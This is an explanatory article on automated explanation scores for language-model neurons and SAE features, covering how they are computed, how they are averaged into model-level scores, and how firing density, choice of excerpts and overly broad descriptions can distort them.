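# Automated explanation scores as a measure of how interpretable a language model's neurons are

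## Why researchers want a single score for how interpretable a model's neurons are

An explanation score measures how well a short written description predicts when a neuron in a language model becomes active. One language model writes the description. A model given only that description then predicts the neuron's activity on a piece of text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in May 2023 to grade individual descriptions. Others have since averaged the scores over many neurons to compare whole models, for instance to argue that a new network design is easier to understand than an ordinary one.

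Automated explanation scoring belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Much of the interest in looking inside models comes from safety. When OpenAI announced the method, it said that a model's outputs alone may not reveal whether the model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception.

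### Neurons and activation functions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and updates that vector layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token separately. If h is the vector that reaches the MLP, Barez and colleagues write its output as

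W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is the activation function. Each neuron gets its input from a weighted sum of the numbers in h, using the weights in one row of W₁. The activation function turns that input into the neuron's activation, a single number for each token. The layer then multiplies each activation by that neuron's vector of weights in W₂ and adds the results to the token's running vector. A neuron's activation therefore measures how strongly a particular pattern is present in h, and the amount the neuron adds to the running vector is proportional to its activation.

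The classic activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is a similar but smooth function, approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x). Both act on each neuron separately. With other functions, a neuron's output also depends on the other neurons in its layer. A top-k rule keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. SoLU, the softmax linear unit, shrinks small values when large ones are present, so inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

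The activation function is also the reason researchers study individual neurons. In a part of the network that contains only linear operations, one could rotate the coordinates with a matrix and undo the rotation in the next step without changing the model's output, so no single coordinate is special. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a function that acts on each coordinate separately prevents this, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that individual neurons correspond to something meaningful.

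Neurons differ widely in how often they fire. A neuron's activation density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and a neuron with low density is called sparse. A top-k rule fixes the average density in advance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 may fire at a time, so the average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand. With GELU, whose output is almost never exactly zero, researchers have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active. Density matters for measurement because a sparse neuron may not fire at all on a random page of text.

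### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are easy to interpret. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that fires on text in base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The neuron also raises the probability the model gives to more such strings. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

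When a neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, it is hard to prove that they share no hidden theme. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this for a well-known neuron in a vision model that responds to cat heads, car fronts and paws, but they think the simpler explanation is that the network has combined several things in one neuron. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the model's behaviour for both of the concepts it responds to. Explanation scores, at least in their original form, concern only what makes a neuron fire.

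The leading account of why polysemantic neurons exist is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but many more at nearly right angles. Features stored in these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so that when one is active, others appear faintly active too. If features are rare, they seldom occur together, and interference matters little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network represented only the two most important. When they were rare, it represented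 more than two, despite the interference. In a real model, a neuron would then help represent many features at once, and anyone examining the inputs that activate it would see a jumble. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

One response is to change the network so that features are less likely to share neurons. SoLU and the top-k rule are both attempts at this. But if superposition lets a small network behave like a larger one, removing it should make the model worse at predicting text.

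The other response leaves the model alone and unpicks its activations afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and each f says how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the f's, so most of them are zero on any given token. The units of this second network are SAE features. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, and found one that fires almost exclusively on Arabic script, which no single neuron in the layer tracked. The rewriting is lossy. Substituting the reconstruction for the real activations gave up 21% of what the layer contributes to predicting text.

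Bricken and colleagues first tried changing the model's architecture, but abandoned that approach because they concluded that it cannot make a language model *fully* monosemantic, with one meaning to each neuron. A small example shows why. A layer has one neuron that either fires or does not, and the text has four equally common situations, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so the neuron ends up polysemantic even though nothing is in superposition. Architectural changes could still make a model partly monosemantic, and researchers have kept building designs that aim for this, so they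 need a way to measure how monosemantic a model's neurons are.

### Reading neurons by hand

A designer who swaps one activation function for another can compare the two models' losses on held-out text within minutes of the end of training to see whether the new model predicts text as well as the old one. There is no equally convenient way to tell whether its neurons have become easier to understand. Bricken and colleagues had the same problem with their autoencoders. They looked for a metric they could use as they would test loss, found none satisfactory, and wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement.

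People are slow to judge whether neurons are interpretable. For the SoLU study, Elhage and colleagues showed annotators, who were among the paper's authors, about 20 text snippets on which a neuron fired heavily. Without knowing which model the neuron came from, the annotators had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. At that pace, the study's 660 neurons would take 11 to 22 hours. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters that is small by current standards, has 307,200 MLP neurons. Judging all of them would take one person between two and a half and five years of full-time work, and the designer of a new architecture would have to repeat it for the next variant.

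Human judgment of neurons is also subjective. Of the three annotators, two judged about 40% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable, while the third judged only about 20% interpretable. When they compared notes, they found that the third annotator had a higher bar and was less willing to ignore weak activations. Neither habit is wrong, but a twofold difference between careful annotators is as large as many effects a designer might hope to detect.

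A quick look also reveals little about the neuron itself. Elhage and colleagues knew this, and described their test as measuring whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation at first glance. They later grew more pessimistic and added a note to the paper saying that strong activations show only what a neuron does when it activates strongly, which is probably a bad guide for designing models with neurons that are easier to interpret. A thorough check takes far more work. One group wrote two papers on a handful of curve-detecting neurons in a vision model. Bricken and colleagues had a blinded annotator examine weak as well as strong activations, and the work limited their comparison to 162 features and neurons.

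### The proposal of May 2023

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated way to interpret neurons. The model under study, called the subject model, is GPT-2 XL. An explainer, GPT-4, receives text examples with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of the neuron. A simulator, also GPT-4, receives the description without the activations and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The neuron's explanation score is the correlation between the simulated and true activations.

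The procedure appeals to researchers because it needs no human annotator, applies the same standard to every neuron and can be run as often as the budget allows, although OpenAI listed heavy computation among its drawbacks. Bills and colleagues ran it on all 307,200 neurons, and most of the descriptions scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored 0.8 or more. Using a lower threshold, the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the description captured more than half the variance in the activations for 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

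The method gave researchers a number they could try to raise, even though it did not make GPT-2 XL understandable. OpenAI immediately reported that training models with different activation functions raised this number. Averaging it over a model's neurons, or over a sample of them, gives a single score for the model. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), a paper about networks that learn to switch off some of their own units, states that a higher average across all neurons suggests better neuron interpretability overall. Korznikov and colleagues support their top-k design with an average over 100 sampled neurons, using a variant of the original score that takes less compute. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), interpretability evaluation now relies mostly on automated pipelines of this kind.

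### Three claims that one number can seem to support

Researchers can easily conclude more from a score than it supports. At least three different claims are involved.

An explanation score is well suited to judging whether a particular explanation is good, because that claim concerns one description, one neuron and a set of texts. The score still depends on which texts are used. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests. The description "fires on Korean text" would score well for this neuron if the test passages were mostly Korean, and badly if they included many HTTP requests.

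A neuron is interpretable if some description exists that a person could understand and that covers what the neuron does. One good explanation is evidence that a neuron is interpretable, but one bad explanation is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since the explainer may be at fault. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which applies such scores to SAE features, allows that some features have no simple interpretation and that some pipelines need tuning. OpenAI reported finding many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand. A description can also score well without explaining what the neuron is for. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops may be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it may be advancing a count of sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

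Designers want a single score so that they can claim one model is more interpretable than another, but this claim requires more of the score than any other use. An average hides how the scores are spread. A model in which 30 neurons out of 100 score 0.9 and the rest score zero has the same mean, 0.27, as a model in which every neuron scores 0.27, yet only the first has any neurons that a researcher could use. The comparison also assumes that the explainer and simulator work equally well on both models. Suppose that one model's neurons mostly respond to single words and the other's to grammatical context. If GPT-4 is better at describing responses to single words, the averages will differ, even if a patient human reader could understand both sets of neurons equally well.

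## How an explanation score is computed

### Describing the neuron

The pipeline starts with a record of when the neuron fires. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on a large collection of 64-token excerpts and stored every neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the collection had 60,000 random excerpts from the model's training data, or 3.84 million tokens. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes on the method, reports 50,000 excerpts.

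For each neuron, the pipeline finds the five excerpts with the highest single activations and passes them to the explainer. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these excerpts led to better descriptions than random ones did.

Raw activations are decimals on a scale that differs from neuron to neuron, so the pipeline converts them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If a neuron's maximum activation is 4.2, then 4.2 becomes 10 and 2.1 becomes 5. The weakest activations become 0, so the explainer's input doesn't distinguish them from no activation.

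The explainer's prompt lists each token on its own line, followed by a tab and the rescaled activation. Tokens on which the neuron does not fire are included with a 0, so the explainer also has evidence of where the neuron is inactive. Lee and colleagues note that this format takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone, so the five excerpts grow from 320 tokens to roughly 1,280. With the solved examples included, the average prompt was 2,338 tokens long. For a neuron that fires on "Monday", "Friday" and "Sunday", a good description would be "days of the week".

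### Simulating the neuron

The simulator should predict activations on excerpts that the explainer was not given, since a description can fit a few passages by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied the method to SAE features, takes the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, gives five to the explainer and keeps another five for scoring. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a paper on a new type of SAE, by contrast, Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same sequences it had used to write the explanation, which makes a high score easier to get.

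In the original method the simulator does not type out its predictions. Its prompt already contains every token of the excerpt, with a slot for an activation beside each one, and a language model assigns a probability to whatever might fill a slot. The pipeline reads off the probabilities p of the numbers 0 to 10 and computes the expected value:

s = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10)

Suppose that for some token the simulator assigns a probability of 70% to 0, 20% to 5 and 10% to 10. The simulated activation is the expected value, 2. Using only the most likely value would give 0 and ignore the 30% probability of a higher activation.

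Reading all the slots in one pass takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. OpenAI's public interface supplied them for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Lee and colleagues both used versions of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) used the open model Llama 2 after OpenAI stopped supplying probabilities for the simulator in its released code. Other studies have the simulator write its predictions as text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes token-level predictions by Gemini Flash, though the prompt printed in the paper is for one number per piece of text. "Simulation scores" from different papers may therefore measure somewhat different things.

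### The correlation

The pipeline now has two numbers for each token, a true activation a and a simulated activation s. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between them:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² ]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of the true and simulated activations, and each sum runs over every token in the scoring excerpts. The score is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and negative if the simulator tends to predict high activations where the true ones are low.

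Take a text of eight tokens with true activations (0, 8, 2, 0, 0, 0, 9, 0) and simulated activations (0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0). The averages are 2.375 and 1.875. The sum on top of the fraction comes to 89.375, and the two sums under the root come to 103.875 and 96.875, so

r = 89.375 / √(103.875 × 96.875) ≈ 0.89

The simulator predicted both peaks, but it missed the weak activation on the third token and predicted that the smaller peak would be the larger one. These errors lowered the score by only about a tenth of the maximum.

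Rescaling the simulated activations or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. If we halve every simulated activation and add 1, the prediction becomes (1, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3.5, 1). The top and bottom of the fraction both halve, so r is still 0.89, even though the simulator now predicts some activity on every silent token. The score therefore measures whether the simulated activations have the right pattern, not the right size. OpenAI's code includes a calibration step that fits a straight line from simulated to true activations, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) points out that this step cannot affect the score as long as the line slopes upwards.

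Large activations affect the score most. A crude prediction of 10 on both peaks and 0 everywhere else, (0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0), scores 0.98. If the simulator misses the second peak, the score falls to 0.59. For a neuron that is usually inactive, a good score depends mostly on finding the few tokens where it fires strongly.

The sums pool the tokens of all the excerpts, so a simulator can score higher by predicting that the neuron is more active on one excerpt than another, even if it cannot predict which tokens in the excerpt are responsible. Computing a correlation within each excerpt and averaging the results would not reward this.

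The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in the true activations that the simulated ones account for after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, 0.5 to 25%, and 0.15 to about 2%.

Bills and colleagues chose correlation partly because it takes little compute. In the same paper, Atkinson and Feucht describe a more demanding test called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. An ablation score of 1 means the replacement did not change the predictions, and a score of 0 means the simulated activations did no better than always using the neuron's average activation. Correlation turned out to be a reasonable substitute for this test, and nearly all later work uses correlation alone.

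### Which excerpts to score on

A score is always computed on a set of excerpts, and Bills and colleagues used two kinds of set. Random-only scoring draws every excerpt at random, while top-and-random scoring mixes random excerpts with some of those that activate the neuron most. In the settings that Bai and Ma adopted from OpenAI's method, each excerpt is 64 tokens long. Random-only scoring uses five random excerpts (320 tokens), and top-and-random scoring uses five random and five top excerpts (640 tokens).

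Random excerpts show how well a description predicts the neuron on ordinary text, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. However, most neurons fire rarely. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* states that random excerpts would be preferable in a large enough sample, but that 640 random tokens will probably contain no strong activations except those of the most common features. Adding top excerpts guarantees that the neuron fires somewhere in the sample, but the sample then no longer resembles ordinary text.

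The random excerpts in that paper all come from those on which the feature's activation varies at least a little, so the feature fires in every one of them. An excerpt drawn at random from all the text would often contain only zero activations. Two studies can therefore both report top-and-random scores but have tested their descriptions on quite different amounts of text where the feature is inactive.

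Anthropic's 2023 variant deals with rare firing differently. Bricken and colleagues shortened the excerpts to nine tokens and used 60 for each feature or neuron, which gives 540 predictions. Six excerpts come from the top of the activation range, 24 come from twelve lower intervals (two from each), and ten are random. The remaining 20 show the tokens that activate the feature most, but in other contexts. They help identify descriptions that name the right word but omit the context it needs. For example, a feature that fires on "the" in texts about machine learning should not fire on "the" in a recipe, so the description "the word 'the'" would lead to a wrong prediction there.

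Bricken and colleagues also replaced Pearson's correlation with Spearman's, which converts each list of activations into ranks before correlating them. In the eight-token example, Spearman's correlation is 0.84, compared with 0.89 for Pearson's. The missed activation of 2 matters more under Spearman's because it ranks directly below the 8. On their data, though, the two measures produced almost identical distributions of scores and led to the same conclusions.

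The sample over-represents text on which the feature fires. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each excerpt according to how common such text is. Most of their features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to the random excerpts. A feature could then score well if the simulator nearly always predicted zero. They kept the unweighted score as their main result.

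Anthropic did not release its code, so other groups have had to rebuild the method from the description. Bai and Ma use 47 excerpts where Anthropic used 60. Most are eight tokens long, and the ten that show a token out of context are three tokens long. Bai and Ma warn that excerpts this short favour sparse activations.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is demanding because the simulator must predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* argues that for SAE features, a yes-or-no judgement of whether the feature fires is nearly as informative. These features are inactive on almost all tokens, so predicting a feature's average activation where it fires and zero elsewhere would capture most of the variance. The crude prediction that scored 0.98 in the eight-token example was of this kind.

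In detection, a language model reads the description and a few unmarked excerpts, and judges which excerpts activate the feature. Fuzzing marks certain tokens, and the model judges whether they fit the description. If the description is "days of the week" and the excerpt is "the shop closes early on Friday", the model should answer yes in detection. In fuzzing, it should answer yes if "Friday" is marked and no if "shop" is marked.

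EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described both methods in July 2024. It divided each feature's activations into ten bands by strength. For detection, it drew five excerpts from each band, 50 in all, and added 20 random excerpts on which the feature does not fire. For fuzzing, it drew seven excerpts from each band, marking tokens on which the feature fires in five and tokens on which it does not fire in the other two. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on excerpts where the correct answer is yes and its accuracy on those where it is no. In detection, a model that always answers yes would be right on 50 of 70 excerpts, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Guessing scores about 0.5 on this scale and about 0 on the correlation scale, so a fuzzing score of 0.7 is a much weaker result than a correlation of 0.7.

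The main advantage of detection and fuzzing is that they cost less than simulation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* estimates the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each with Llama 70B, an open model. Detection costs $588 and fuzzing $676. Simulation costs about $3,600 if the pipeline can read all the slots at once, and $18,700 if the model has to generate its answers token by token. At the same rates, scoring the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would cost about $2,000 with fuzzing and between $11,000 and $57,000 with simulation.

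The same paper compared the methods on 800 explanations of SAE features. Simulation scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores, so detection and simulation rank explanations quite differently. One reason is that detection does not require the model to find the right token. Fuzzing does test tokens, but it is easier than simulation. One feature, described as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing required only the simple task of telling a marked link from other marked text, while the simulator had to work out which part of the link activates the feature.

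Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, and their disagreement with it does not show that they are worse. In one test, people rated how well each of 81 descriptions fitted at least five excerpts. Fuzzing scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The differences are uncertain with so few descriptions, but the results give no clear reason to treat simulation as the standard for judging the other methods. Researchers still cannot compare a fuzzing score for one model with a simulation score for another.

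### From neuron scores to a model-level score

The usual way to get a score for a whole model is to take the plain average of the scores of its n neurons:

model-level score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Bai and Ma average over the neurons in each layer and then over layers, leaving out the last layer. Most studies can afford to score only a sample. *Jumping Ahead* compares types of SAE by their average score over 1,000 features each. Lee and colleagues drew the same number of neurons from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, 20 per layer with GPT-3.5 as the explainer and 10 per layer with the more expensive GPT-4. Each layer therefore counts equally in the average, which represents the whole model only because every layer has the same number of neurons, 6,400.

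The standard error of a sample average is the standard deviation of the neuron scores divided by the square root of the number of neurons. With GPT-4 as the explainer and the original prompt, Lee and colleagues found an average of 0.121 over 480 random neurons, with a standard error of about 0.005. If two models had each been measured this way, their averages would have to differ by about 0.014 before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of neurons. With 100 neurons per model, the number in the top-k study by Korznikov and colleagues, the same spread of scores would require a difference of about 0.03. The standard error doesn't measure how the averages would change with another simulator, or if someone trained the same two models again from different random starting weights.

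Instead of averaging the scores, one can count the neurons that score above a threshold, as OpenAI did with 0.8. The two methods can rank models in opposite orders. If one in ten of a model's neurons scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, its average is 0.135. A model in which every neuron scores 0.3 has more than twice that average but no neurons above 0.8.

Both summaries also treat every neuron as equally important. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to this for SAE features because a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activity. They examined SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features and found that the ten features that fired most often made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They therefore group features by their average share of the activation before judging how interpretable they are. The features with the largest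 shares were systematically less interpretable, a pattern that a plain average would hide.

A neuron that never fires in the scoring excerpts has no score, because its true activations are all zero and the correlation formula divides by zero. Bai and Ma leave such neurons out, which removes some of GPT-2's neurons from their random-only results. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is stricter, skipping any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 excerpts. Bricken and colleagues exclude 168 features that never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, together 11% of the 4,096 features in their main SAE.

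The formula also fails when the neuron fires but the simulator predicts the same value for every token, usually zero. Bricken and colleagues gave these cases a score of zero, which seems right because the description failed to predict anything. A neuron that never fired in the excerpts is different, because the excerpts couldn't test its description.

Leaving out neurons that never fire in the scoring excerpts, rather than counting them as zero, can change a model's score by more than the sampling error. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 neurons never fire in those excerpts and the other 60 average 0.3. The model's score is 0.3 if the silent neurons are left out and 0.18 if they count as zero. If one model is much sparser than another, this choice alone could determine which scores higher.

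### OpenAI's results for GPT-2 XL

Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of what the neuron does when it fires strongly. OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting".

Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of only 0.147 in layer 10, which, when squared, corresponds to about 2% of the variance. A score of 0.718 was higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of all the neurons.

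OpenAI released the explanations and scores for every neuron, along with an online viewer, and other researchers then used the scores to choose neurons to study. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores were mostly in early layers. They also rescored a random sample of neurons whose published score was above 0.35, using GPT-4 as the explainer, the original prompt, and a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The new scores averaged 0.23. The change of simulator probably explains part of the drop, but some neurons will also have passed the threshold by luck, because they were first scored on excerpts that happened to suit their descriptions, and that luck would not carry over to a second scoring.

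## How firing rate, choice of text and broad explanations move the score

An explanation score is a correlation, so it depends partly on how often the neuron fires. A new activation function can make neurons fire ten or a hundred times less often. Anyone comparing scores before and after such a change needs to know how much of the difference comes from the firing rate alone.

### One simulator at three firing rates

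The effect is easiest to calculate for an idealised neuron that is either on (1) or off (0) at each token. Let p be its activation density, the fraction of tokens on which it is on. The simulator also predicts 1 or 0. Its hit rate h is the fraction of the neuron's firings that it predicts, and its false-alarm rate f is the fraction of silent tokens on which it wrongly predicts a firing. Over the whole text, the simulator predicts a firing on a fraction of tokens

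q = ph + (1 − p)f

The neuron fires and the simulator predicts it on a fraction ph of tokens. If the two were unrelated, that would happen on a fraction pq. The difference, ph − pq, is the covariance, and it simplifies to p(1 − p)(h − f). An on/off quantity with average p has variance p(1 − p), so dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r = (h − f) · √[ p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ]

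Take a simulator that predicts 90% of firings and raises a false alarm on 2% of silent tokens.

| Activation density p | Fraction of tokens flagged, q | Share of flagged tokens on which the neuron fires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 83% | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 31% | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 4% | 0.19 |

The error rates are the same in every row, yet the score falls from 0.85 to 0.19. In the last row, the neuron fires on one token in a thousand, but the simulator flags about 21 of them. False alarms cause nearly all of the drop. Without them, the score would be about 0.94 or 0.95 at all three densities. Lowering every prediction by the same factor doesn't change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. To raise the score, the simulator has to give its false alarms lower values than its hits.

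An architecture that makes neurons sparser therefore lowers their scores by arithmetic alone if the error rates stay the same, but they may not. If the false-alarm rate fell a hundredfold along with the density, from 0.02 to 0.0002, the score at p = 0.001 would be 0.86. Some of that fall is plausible, since a sparser neuron may respond to something more specific that the simulator rarely confuses with anything else. But false alarms also come from the simulator's own slips, and there is no reason for those to become rarer when the neuron fires less often.

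Human raters have the same problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that even a small error rate can greatly lower the correlation for a rare concept, because false positives outnumber true ones. They found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk mislabelled about 13% of images. With that error rate and one rater per image, the formula gives a score of 0.07 to a perfect description of a neuron that fires on one image in a thousand.

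The low correlation in the table's last row reflects a real problem, since a researcher who used the description to find the neuron's firings would be wrong 96% of the time. Balanced accuracy is 0.94 in every row. It doesn't change with density, but it is also barely affected by the false alarms. The fall in correlation from 0.85 to 0.19 is not evidence that the neuron has become harder to describe.

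### Which texts enter the sample

The p in the formula is the density in the scored sample, so it depends on how the pipeline selects text. If a neuron never fires in that sample, the correlation is undefined. In random-only scoring with 320 tokens, a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand, the average in Korznikov and colleagues' top-k model, has a 73% chance of never firing. At one token in ten thousand, the chance is 97%. These figures treat tokens as independent, but real firings cluster in particular documents, which makes it even more likely that a neuron never fires in the sample.

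A pipeline can drop such neurons, but the average then describes only the ones that happened to fire. It can also keep only excerpts in which the neuron fires, but this raises the density. For the neuron in the table's last row, the average density rises from 0.001 to about 0.0037 among 320-token samples with at least one firing, and the simulator's score rises from 0.19 to 0.35. Some features are never scored, because the 20-excerpt minimum in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* also applies, rules out those that fire less than about once in 160,000 tokens.

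Top-and-random scoring raises the density much further. Suppose each of the five top excerpts contains one strong firing and the neuron otherwise fires at its usual rate. With the same simulator, a tenfold drop in the neuron's density, from 0.001 to 0.0001, then lowers the score only from 0.50 to 0.48. On ordinary text, the same drop would lower the score from 0.19 to 0.06.

Top-and-random sets can also favour the sparser neuron. A description that covers all of a neuron's strongest firings but only half of the rest, with no false alarms, would score about 0.7 on a large sample of ordinary text, whether the neuron fired on 5% of tokens or 0.1%. In a top-and-random set of 640 tokens, the denser neuron has about 32 ordinary firings, of which the description misses half, and the description scores 0.74. The sparser neuron has less than one ordinary firing on average, so almost all of its firings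 in the set are the strong ones the description was written to fit, and the description scores 0.97.

Sparsity can lower a model's score on random text and raise it on a top-and-random set without changing how understandable the neurons are. Excerpt length also affects the score, because a firing takes up a larger share of a shorter excerpt. Of the two architectures Bai and Ma compared, one scored higher on long excerpts and the other on short ones. Part of a top-and-random score also comes from distinguishing excerpts where the neuron fires from those where it doesn't, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* measures that part separately.

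One way to guard against this is to report both kinds of score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* did so when comparing SAE features with several simpler ways of choosing directions in a model's activations. Random-only scores were much lower than top-and-random scores, but SAE features scored higher than the alternatives on both, especially in early layers. The paper argues that random text probably understates the SAE features' advantage, because these features are sparser. Top-and-random scoring can overstate it, so density alone is unlikely to explain a ranking that holds under both.

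Across the features in the same paper, top-and-random scores had correlations of roughly 0.2 with skew and kurtosis, which measure how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a few large values. We would expect positive correlations if rare, strong firing raises scores, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 4% of the variation. These results only hint at how strong the effects are in practice, because skew and kurtosis are not the same as density, and some features were also harder for anyone to describe than others.

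Even with a fixed sampling rule, the score depends on which texts are drawn. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored the same SAE features on repeated random draws of text. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the draw accounted for 59% of the total variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest on another.

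Much of this noise cancels in an average over a few hundred features, so it affects a list of the best neurons more than a model-level score. The choice of corpus is a bigger problem for averages. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora, which included Wikipedia and computer code. Some of that range may reflect real differences, since a feature for programming syntax rarely fires on Wikipedia. But two groups that used different corpora could report scores 0.14 apart for the same SAE.

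### Descriptions that are too broad

Top-and-random sets can also give a high score to a description that is too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that fires at the end of the phrase "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that applies to every use of "stop" gets a high score, although it is wrong about sentences such as "the bus stop is closed".

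Recall is the share of a neuron's firings that the description predicts, which is the hit rate h. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. The description "stop" has perfect recall but poor precision. Gao and colleagues say that the explanation score depends disproportionately on recall.

Suppose a top-and-random set has 640 tokens and the neuron fires on five of them, once in each top excerpt. If no other "stop" occurs in the set, the description "stop" predicts exactly those five tokens and scores 1. Now replace 15 of the silent tokens with plain uses of the word. The simulator flags 20 tokens, of which five are right, so

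- p = 5/640 ≈ 0.0078
- h = 1
- f = 15/635 ≈ 0.024
- q = 20/640 ≈ 0.031

and r ≈ 0.49. One plain use would have brought the score down to 0.91, and five would have brought it down to 0.70.

Plain uses of "stop" can come only from text on which the neuron is silent, and the set contains little relevant text of that kind. If one token in 5,000 were a plain "stop", the 320 random tokens would include one in about 6% of samples. In the other 94%, the random half would contain no evidence against the broad description.

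A description can also be too narrow. EleutherAI, discussing a similar feature, gives the example of a description that mentions "stop" after "don't" but omits other phrases that activate the feature. If two of the five firings above follow "can't", the narrow description misses them and scores 0.77. The top-and-random set without plain uses of "stop" therefore ranks the broad description, "stop" (1.00), above the narrow one, "stop after don't" (0.77). On ordinary text in which three in four uses of "stop" are plain, the broad description would score about 0.5 and the narrow one still about 0.77, so the selected texts rank the two in the wrong order.

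Gao and colleagues expect this failure to worsen as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. When a feature responds to only one use of a word, a broad description gets more of the word's other uses wrong, and each of those is less likely to appear in a few hundred random tokens. Similarly, if an architecture makes neurons sparser, their descriptions could become less precise while the top-and-random score stays the same or rises.

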